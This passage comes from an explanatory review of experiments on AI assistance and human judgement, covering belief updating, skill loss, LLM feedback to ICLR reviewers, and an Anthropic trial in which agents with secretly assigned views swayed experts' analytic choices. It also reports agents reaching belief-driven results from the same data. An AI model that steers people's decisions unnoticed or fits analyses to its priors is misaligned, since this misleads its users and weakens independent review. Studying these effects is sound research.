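In 78.6% of the pairs, the posterior matched the prior, and 32 participants never changed an answer. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. The AI's accuracy was 76.3%, so they gained about 30% of what they could have gained by copying the AI. They received no feedback, and their accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 photographs.

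The AI's verdict was "more likely over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. A Bayesian who knew these rates and treated the AI's verdict as independent of their own impression would multiply their odds that a person was over 21 by 2.75 after "more likely over 21" and divide them by 4 after "more likely under 21". The table applies this rule to some typical priors.

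| Prior that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Participants' average posterior | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

By this benchmark, participants updated too much when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure. But the benchmark takes their priors as given, and people who are right only 62% of the time probably shouldn't be 97.5% sure. Suppose that when participants gave a 2.5% chance of someone being over 21, the person was over 21 in 20% of cases. A Bayesian starting from 20% would move to 41%, so the participants' move to 32% would have been too small. Whether an update is too large or too small can therefore depend on how well calibrated the prior was.

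Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants the AI's accuracy and its rates of correct verdicts. This hardly changed how they updated. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, those who had been told its accuracy said 68% on average and the others said 67%. Stating an assistant's accuracy in the interface may therefore have little effect. The team also reanalyzed data from the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues and found suggestive evidence that professionals, too, update more when a confident AI contradicts a near-certain opinion.

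People can also learn about an AI's reliability from its results, but they do so slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy in each task. As participants saw how it performed, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy at roughly half the Bayesian rate. They also carried those beliefs into the next task. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three to four points higher in the next. Similarly, someone who has watched an assistant write good code might expect too much of its literature reviews.

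### Help now, habits later and skill without the tool

Using an AI can improve today's decision, change how well a person uses the AI next month, and change how well they work without it. Wang and Baiocchi define a separate effect for each. The following invented figures show the share of correct decisions that people with different histories of AI use make in the last week of a ten-week trial.

| History | Correct in week 10 |
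|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Got the AI for the first time in week 10 | 78% |
| Had the AI every week | 75% |
| Had the AI for nine weeks, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is how much the AI helps a first-time user, here 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is how much earlier use changes that help, here 75 − 78 = −3 points. It would be negative if people had become careless or started to ignore the AI, and positive if they had learned when to trust it. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, here 66 − 70 = −4 points.

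An ordinary trial, which gives some people the AI throughout and others nothing, measures only the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example it would show a benefit of five points, but not the fading help or the lost skill. Estimating the immediate and habituation effects separately also requires giving people the AI for the first time on randomly staggered dates. Estimating the skilling effect requires taking the AI away from others on staggered dates. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that does both and keeps some people with the AI throughout and some without it. This design requires a larger trial. Ten weeks produce 20 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 20 people to cover them all, and many more for a useful estimate.

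The framework also assumes that the AI recommends a single decision and stays the same during the trial. These assumptions are a poor fit for a research assistant that writes long answers and whose developer may replace the model halfway through.

The experiments above cover only parts of this scheme. Kovach and colleagues measured how much the AI helped on each photograph by comparing the prior with the posterior. Hegeman and colleagues measured performance after the AI was gone, but they compared three displays with one another, without a control group that never saw an AI. Their experiment therefore tests which display teaches better, but not how AI exposure compares with ordinary practice.

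Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes losing an AI's help from losing skill. Suppose a fact-checker gets 70% of claims right before using an AI. A month later they get 85% right with it and 70% without it. Their accuracy falls 15 points when the tool is removed, but they have lost no skill. To measure learning, Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to practise with or without an AI, waiting, and then testing everyone on new claims without AI. If the AI group does worse than the unaided group, it may still have learned something, only less than it would have by practising unaided. The protocol therefore includes a third group that does an unrelated task.

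### What remains when the AI is gone

Randomised experiments have found that using an AI can either harm or improve people's later performance without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports on 1,222 people who did mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but once they lost it, their performance dropped sharply and they were less persistent. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gains from an AI assistant carried over to a follow-up exercise without it. Participants with less education improved modestly, and those with more education showed no sign of harm.

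Both studies tested people soon after they had used the AI, so neither provides much evidence about lasting skill. The kind of help the AI gave may explain some of the disagreement. Trattner describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted access to an AI lowered how well students later performed without it, while a tutor version designed to support learning largely avoided this.

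The most direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to detect polyps. The team compared only procedures done without the AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

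The fall of six points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the procedures were independent. But the same 19 endoscopists did all of them, so a bad few months for some would affect many procedures. The patients may also have changed, particularly if the centres used the AI more for some kinds of patient than others. Randomly staggering when endoscopists gain and lose access to the AI would help to distinguish a loss of skill from these explanations.

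## Peer reviewers given AI feedback

A peer reviewer critiques a paper and scores it, so an AI tool can improve the critique without changing the reviewer's opinion of the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that recorded both critiques and scores at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

Each ICLR paper gets about four reviewers. They describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses, ask questions, and score its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall merit, as well as their own confidence. The authors then reply in writing during the rebuttal stage, and reviewers can change their scores before the organisers decide which papers to accept.

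### What the AI could comment on

Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal sets. The AI would give feedback on none of the reviews in the first set, a random half in the second and all of them in the third. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. Because whole papers were randomised, the team could compare acceptance rates as well as individual reviews. In the second set, control reviewers could later read their colleagues' revised reviews of the same paper, which may have made the feedback and control groups look more alike.

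An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it alongside the paper. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth checked them and removed trivial ones, and a fifth put them in the right format. The system could comment on three kinds of problem:

- vague or unsupported criticism, such as calling a paper unoriginal without naming similar work;
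- questions or objections that the paper already answered, in which case the system had to quote the passage;
- unprofessional remarks about the authors.

The system was not given the reviewer's scores and was instructed not to comment on them. It was designed to improve the reviewer's existing points, so it did not suggest new ones. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback. Reviewers knew that an AI had written it and could ignore it.

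Four automated tests checked that the feedback suggested an improvement, addressed the reviewer instead of the authors, did more than restate the review, and had the correct format. If the feedback failed twice, the reviewer received none. The fourth copy of the model, rather than these tests, was used to check whether the feedback was true.

According to Thakkar and colleagues, the system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain that the reviewer was wrong. Comments about misunderstandings were the most likely to change a reviewer's opinion, since they contained information about the paper. Nearly half of the feedback consisted of requests to make a concern about methods more specific.

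### Many revised reviews, few revised scores

Of the 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The table compares reviewers who had feedback with the control group.

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with revised text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 807 | 855 |
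| Average length of reviewers' responses, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% figure excludes 3,521 reviews that the team assigned to receive feedback but that got none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers had revised none of these, 22.4% of the whole feedback group would have been revised, so the feedback did prompt revisions.

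Reviewers who revised their reviews after feedback added about 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise and tended to have submitted early. Being assigned to receive feedback added an average of 14 words. Control reviewers who revised must have added roughly 55 to 75 words each to produce their group's average of seven, so the feedback seems to have increased the number of revisions more than their length.

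Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The team had picked these cases from reviews that adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, so the result does not apply to every revision. Length can also mislead people who judge reviews. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators at NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference, rated reviews padded with uninformative text more highly than the shorter originals.

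Reviewers can improve the wording of a review without changing their minds. One reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might work for detecting objects or dividing an image into parts, and the reviewer added those questions almost word for word below the original complaint. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The second reviewer had probably learned something about the paper, but their opinion of it may not have improved.

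The best evidence of a direct effect on reviewers' opinions is the change in scores before the authors replied. Feedback led about one more reviewer in 170 to change at least one score, a statistically significant increase of 0.6 percentage points, but the average changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

The small change in scores may understate how much opinions moved. Reviewers had already committed to a score when the feedback arrived, and some may have become more or less sure of a judgement without changing the score. The AI was also not trying to change scores, so we can infer little from this result about an assistant that offers its own verdict on a paper.

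Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their text were more likely than the others to lower their soundness score and raise their confidence score. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that these reviewers became more confident in their assessments. They may have reread the paper and found a flaw, but conscientious reviewers might have done that without the feedback. The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between the randomised groups. The confidence scores are general self-ratings that nobody checked against an outcome, so a rise would not show better calibration.

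A later experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, found a similar contrast between text and scores. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) started with papers whose authors had agreed to AI-assisted reviewing and randomly moved 10% of them to reviewers who were forbidden to use language models. Many reviewers of the other papers could use the models to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

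Reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the policy that allowed AI. The average score was 3.32 out of 6 with AI allowed and 3.31 without, reviewers' confidence was 3.55 and 3.57 out of 5, and the conference accepted 26.5% and 27.0% of the papers. A separate comparison covered reviewers who were randomly assigned to the two policies and assessed the same 940 papers. Their average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

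In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers forbidden to use a language model said they had used one. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the policy, which is probably weaker than the effect of using AI. The averages could also hide opposite effects, as they did in the radiology experiment.

### What the authors' replies changed

Scores change much more often after the authors reply, which makes it harder to say what caused the changes. In the ICLR trial, feedback to reviewers led authors to write 6% longer replies, and reviewers' responses were 5.5% longer. Reviewers who received feedback were then slightly more likely to change a score, but the average score change again did not differ significantly between groups.

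Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper's experiments are too limited. After receiving AI feedback, the reviewer asks for a test on a particular dataset. The authors run the test, the method works, and the reviewer raises the score. The reviewer changed their mind for a good reason, but the evidence came from the authors. The AI helped the reviewer ask a better question, which is useful to a conference, but it would be a mistake to judge the reviewer's change of mind by the AI's accuracy.

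Comparing only discussions of the same length would not isolate the AI's direct influence, because the feedback itself lengthened discussions and reviewers who are open to persuasion may also discuss a paper for longer. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found an average of 2.21 conversational turns when reviewers raised their 2025 scores and 1.47 when they left them unchanged, but this correlation does not show which caused which. An experiment could separate the AI's direct influence from its effect through discussion by letting reviewers revise their reviews after AI feedback, then randomly showing authors either the original or the revised version. If scores rose more when authors saw the revised version, the better discussion would be the likely cause.

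Reviewers who revised their text after feedback also raised most of their scores more during the rebuttal than those who did not. However, they chose to revise, so they may already have been more engaged.

Acceptance is an even less direct measure of any one person's belief, because the organisers make the decision and places are limited. The difference in acceptance rates, 1.5 percentage points, was not statistically significant. If the papers were divided evenly among the three groups, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.3 to +3.3 points, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Zou and Thakkar write in the conference's own summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, that the result fits the system's aim of improving discussion without arguing for or against a paper.

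### Scores that rise without AI feedback

ICLR scores also rise during the rebuttal in years when reviewers get no AI feedback. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.14 in 2024, the year before the trial, and from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025. If every reviewer had received feedback in 2025, someone who only compared ratings before and after the rebuttal might have attributed the whole 0.37-point rise to the AI.

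Some of the rise may come from reviewers influencing one another. Many changed their scores, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews' release, before most authors would have had time to write a careful reply. A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' ratings were the strongest predictors of a change. Kargaran and colleagues note that they had no control group of reviewers who could not see the other ratings, so they could not attribute the convergence in scores to influence alone.

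The changes are also mostly increases. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings on 2025 papers that had reached a decision and lowered only 1.5%. Reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered just one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above.

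After these changes, reviewers agreed with each other more. As with the biosecurity experts' estimates, either learning or social pressure could explain this. Arbuzov and colleagues tested what happens without learning by applying the observed pattern of changes to simulated reviewers who received no new information. The correlation between two reviews of the same 2025 paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26. But the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, judging quality by what many independent reviewers would agree on. Real rebuttals contain information, so real discussions may work better than in the simulation.

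A more informative check comes from 2021, when NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. If discussion had brought both committees closer to the truth about each paper, their scores should have moved closer together. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the correlation between the committees' average scores hardly changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

The same arrangement could provide a better test of AI feedback. Each reviewer would state the probability that a second committee would accept the paper, both before and after receiving the feedback. Researchers would then score those probabilities against the second committee's decision. The decision would not establish the paper's true quality, but it would provide a common standard, which a merit score does not.

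### Rating the same idea twice

Experts may rate the same idea differently the second time, even with no rebuttal and no colleagues to agree with. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two surveys. Each survey included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, taken from a recent paper in the participant's field. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

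The first version of the study covered 57 researchers, after excluding three for extreme inconsistency, and reported that ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.61 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.005). The latest version covers 63 researchers, who rated the idea again after a median of 23 days. The average rise is now 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01 (p = 0.121), which is weak evidence that researchers as a group became more generous.

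The evidence that individual ratings are unstable is much stronger. The intraclass correlation between the two surveys, which would be 1 if everyone's ratings were perfectly consistent, was 0.586. A single researcher's rating would have to change by more than about 4.4 points for an investigator to be reasonably confident that the change was more than ordinary variation. A move from 4 to 8 after using an AI assistant would be too small.

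Averaging over many people reduces random variation but does not remove a shared drift. Suppose researchers rate an idea at 5.0 on average, use an AI assistant for three weeks, then rate it at 5.5. If a control group without the assistant moves from 5.0 to 5.44 over the same period, the assistant's estimated effect is 0.06 points rather than 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in their own study. After the first survey, they tuned an AI system to each participant's ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The AI-generated ideas then scored 0.29 points higher. After the team subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, this gain became a loss of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have helped a little or done some harm. The correction also relies on ratings of AI-generated ideas drifting in the same way as ratings of the repeated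 idea, which was stronger and written by a human.

The cause of any drift is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the order of the ideas, the time of day or the gap between surveys explained it, but participants may have recognised the repeated idea or read something relevant in the meantime. They may also have started rating more leniently without changing their opinion of the idea. Asking them to rank ideas or to predict a checkable result would reduce the last problem.

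Unstable ratings create another false effect when investigators choose cases because the first rating was low. Suppose the average rating is 6, an expert gives one idea a 3, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.586. With no tool and no general drift, the expected second rating is

6 + 0.586 × (3 − 6) = 4.24.

The rating should therefore rise by about 1.2 points on its own, because some unusually low ratings are low by chance. If a company tested its assistant only on ideas experts initially disliked, the ideas' ratings would improve even if the assistant did nothing. A control group chosen in the same way would show the same rise.

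## Analysts whose AI agent favoured an option chosen at random

Many research decisions have no correct answer. Two competent analysts can measure a farm's productivity in different ways and reach different conclusions, and no later event will prove either wrong. An investigator can't score accuracy on such a decision, but can choose at random which option an AI favours and measure how often people choose that option.

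In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reported a trial in which an AI agent favoured an option chosen at random. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes. Each of them analysed a dataset with Claude Code and recommended a policy. The trial came from Anthropic, which makes the agent. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), begins with a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

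### Four choices and a recommendation

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service, in which about 40% had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend or end the service, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board left the definition of productivity and three other choices to the analysts. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. The agreement rates in the table come from a detailed Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

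| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose what their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to its production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

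Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. Adjusting levels means comparing the two groups directly and correcting statistically for their differences. A statistician could defend either method, but the choice of measure depends more on what the board wants, because a farm that spends heavily on fertiliser can look productive per hectare and wasteful per dollar.

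For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option an analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody told the analysts about the coin flips. According to a German report on the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them guessed that the agent's views were assigned.

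The coin flips matter because people and an AI can agree without influencing each other. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without any advice. If the agent always recommended it too, they would agree 90% of the time even if every analyst ignored the agent. With a coin deciding the agent's view, analysts who ignore the agent will agree with it 90% of the time when it favours yield per hectare and 10% of the time when it favours yield per unit of cost. On average, they will agree in

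0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

of cases. The answer is 50% however popular either option is, so agreement above 50% is a sign of influence. The investigator doesn't need to know which option is better, or even what the analysts thought beforehand.

### How often the coin decided

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of the four analytical decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. When the coin falls evenly, the two figures are linked:

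effect = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

The 72-point figure better measures how many decisions depended on the agent. If no analyst deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the coin determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the option the agent favoured by chance.

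In 38 of roughly 200 decisions, the analyst had stated a preference before seeing which option the agent favoured. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it favoured theirs, a difference that Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate at 53 points (p < 0.001). If random assignment divided the 38 cases evenly, the 60% is based on about 19 decisions and has a margin of error of about 22 points. Even the low end of that range would be a lot of switching by people who had already taken a position on a question in their own speciality.

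One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before involving the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

A short report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably predicted less influence. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate difference between, say, analysts with two years' experience and those with ten.

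### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent's view of the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's view also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that could easily be chance as well (p = 0.110).

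Analysts had less to argue about when they reached the recommendation, because they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. But the agent had already influenced how they produced the estimate. Each of the four choices could change the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. If the service seems to raise productivity by 5% on one measure and 2% on another, the choice of measure largely determines the recommendation.

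In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the agent's assigned views on the four analytical choices to predict whether analysts would recommend extending or ending the service. The predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The gap between 82% and 61% may exaggerate the evidence. The published percentages imply that only about 38 analysts made a clear recommendation, while the rest chose a compromise such as a one-year trial. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves two or three analysts for each. A rule that picked the more common recommendation within each combination would be right for about 76% of these analysts even if the agent had no influence at all. Luck would help less if the rule were simpler or if investigators tested it on new analysts. The way the task worked is a stronger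 reason to believe in the indirect effect, because the agent changed the analysts' choices and those choices changed the estimates.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, a survey asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over its alternative. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately, but their explanations seldom revealed the agent's part in them:

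- 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word.
- 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.
- 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own.

The 15% figure shows that a reader can't detect the agent's influence from an analyst's explanation, but it doesn't show how much the analyst knew about that influence. When asked why they used difference-in-differences, most people will give a statistical reason because the question calls for one. They may still remember that the agent suggested it. Also, 48% did not call the recommendation more their own, which is another reason not to conclude that the analysts were unaware of where their opinions had come from.

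It is also hard to tell whether analysts took the repeated arguments from the agent. The agent made the best honest case for the option it favoured, and an experienced analyst might have thought of the same reasons unaided. Counting how often people without an AI gave those reasons would show how much overlap to expect. Near-verbatim repetition is much harder to explain as independent thinking.

A more direct test would be to ask analysts, for each decision, how likely they would have been to choose differently if the agent had argued for the other side. If they understood its influence, their answers should average about 72%. An average of 20% would show that they greatly underestimated it.

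Experts in another field did deny such an influence outright. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, were as strongly affected by those prices as undergraduates were. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

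The causal analysts' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had followed the agent. They rated their confidence from 0 (little better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on the recommendation). Those who had followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. Both averages seem high, given that another defensible measure of productivity might have reversed the recommendation.

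### Why they might have followed it

The most obvious explanation is that the agent persuaded the analysts. It gave good reasons, and analysts who had already taken a side often abandoned it after hearing them. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

Some analysts may have been indifferent, with little reason to argue when a capable assistant suggested one of two acceptable options. Indifference fits the many decisions on which analysts had expressed no opinion. It fits the 60% of switches less well, though some of those analysts may have had only a mild preference. Analysts may also have thought a choice unimportant because they had not yet seen how much it changed the estimate.

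Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first figure or proposal a person sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. It would also explain the estate agents' valuations. According to KIberblick, the AI agent stated its view before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. But analysts who stated their own view first should have anchored on that, and when the agent contradicted them, most gave it up, so anchoring isn't the whole explanation.

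The analysts may also have delegated the decisions. They neither took a side nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. Someone who hires an assistant to build a statistical model may regard such choices as part of the assistant's job. The analyst who had prepared for 40 minutes would have given the same reply whether they found the agent's arguments convincing or decided that two choices were not worth another discussion.

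Two variants of the experiment would help separate these explanations. In the first, the agent would name an option without giving reasons. Its influence should fall sharply if analysts were following the arguments, but much less if they were indifferent, anchored or delegating. In the second, the agent would argue equally well for both options in a random order. If anchoring matters, analysts should more often choose the option they read about first.

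Most of the analysts may have responded reasonably. A system that is good at statistics gave them a sound argument for one option, and they had no reason to suspect that the option had been picked by coin flip. People discount a lawyer's argument because they know the lawyer represents a client, but these analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side. The evidence each analyst received could therefore have justified a change of mind, even though the choices as a group depended mostly on chance. The usual definition of over-reliance doesn't apply, because the agent's advice was not wrong.

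### One task, and an agent told to take sides

The trial used a single synthetic dataset. The analysts had all passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist who has argued about yield measures for 15 years might be harder to influence.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Late registration lets researchers adjust a plan after seeing early results, which would matter most for a borderline finding such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation. Such adjustment is unlikely to explain the 72-point effect, which comes from a simple comparison between randomised groups.

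The more serious limit is that the agent had instructions to argue for its option. An ordinary agent might mention its choice in passing, or make it in the code without saying so. The trial doesn't show whether that would influence analysts less, because nobody argues for the choice, or more, because nobody notices it.

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent found serious errors of method or coding in six of these 11 analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. If errors were equally common in both groups, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur about once in 1,800 trials. But 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or in familiarity with modern tools.

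Even if the agent was responsible for only part of that improvement, a cooperative would have good reason to want its analysts to use one, because a coding error can make an analysis useless whichever measure of productivity the analyst chose. The agent seems to have helped with questions that have a right answer, but it also seems to have strongly influenced the answers to questions that don't. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will notice only the improvement.

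### When every analyst has the same agent

When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent on the task without assigning it any views, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. In normal use, where nobody randomly assigns the option an agent favours, its influence would then push every analyst in the same direction.

Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical choices. Two of them would make the same four choices one time in 16, or about 6%. Now suppose the agent always favours the same options, and each analyst independently goes along with it 86% of the time. Two analysts would agree on any one choice with a probability of

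0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76,

and on all four about a third of the time. A reader who sees several teams agree might take it as evidence that they are right, although the teams have learned nothing more about farming. IT之家 reports a warning from the researchers about this kind of false consensus, which could also weaken reviews of AI safety if the reviewers all depend on the same model.

An agent's preferences can also depend on the subject. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents the same numerical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records labelled the exposure "alcohol", "COVID-19 vaccination" or "X". In the main version, the exposure roughly doubled the odds of a diagnosis under every label.

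Yang first measured which claims the agents found more plausible. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure was harmful when it was labelled as alcohol, which fitted their earlier beliefs, and least likely when it was labelled as vaccination. Tasks about election fraud and military forecasts showed the same pattern. Some agents also chose different statistical models or searched for longer depending on the label. When Yang gave the agents less freedom to choose an analysis, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

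Using earlier knowledge is often sensible, and Yang does not treat it as a fault in itself. But the user may have wanted to know only what the data show. If the agent's conclusion already includes its belief that alcohol causes cancer, a user who adds their own knowledge about alcohol will count that knowledge twice, much as the radiologists did with the X-rays.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

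An agent with a strong belief can find an analysis that supports that belief without making an obvious mistake. Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026) on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two personas, each stating one side's belief in a short paragraph. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

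Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, which produced 160 reports. On all four questions, the opposing personas reported systematically different results. On immigration, the average gap between them was 0.020 on the study's scale, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data in an earlier project. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the team shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

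The records of the agents' work show that the gap arose after the first round, in which the two personas got nearly identical results. When both found a similar negative association between immigration and support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent added controls in case differences between countries had distorted it. Both reactions are reasonable, but the agents were more sceptical of results that conflicted with their personas, so their later models diverged. At the end, the agents also tended to report a model that suited their persona better than the average model from their last round did.

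An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Miao and colleagues then assigned three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics to each of 40 of the analyses, without telling them that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

This doesn't quite establish that the 31 analyses were sound. Individual reviewers passed only 69% of the analyses they saw, and agreement between them was low (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers worked from a summary about as detailed as a typical published article, so, like peer reviewers at a journal, they could not see the other 99 models.

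*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found no such effect on the immigration question. Two coding agents received an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, but each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The amount of searching may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Miao and colleagues saw almost no gap after ten models and a clear one after 100, so an agent that stops early has less opportunity to drift. The wording of the beliefs may also have mattered.

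Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If AI agents try 200 plausible analyses and six produce an effect at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. In the earlier project with human researchers, 13.5% of the reported results fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, more than one would expect if the researchers had chosen among plausible analyses at random.

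The m-value might not have revealed the agent's influence on the cooperative's analysts. Both options were common and defensible for every choice, so an analyst who followed the agent would often get an unremarkable result. The method also relies on AI agents to find the plausible analyses. If those agents nearly always favour the same options, as the agent without assigned views did, the range of plausible analyses may look narrower than it is, and a reasonable analysis that uses other options may look extreme.

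### Asking for the other side

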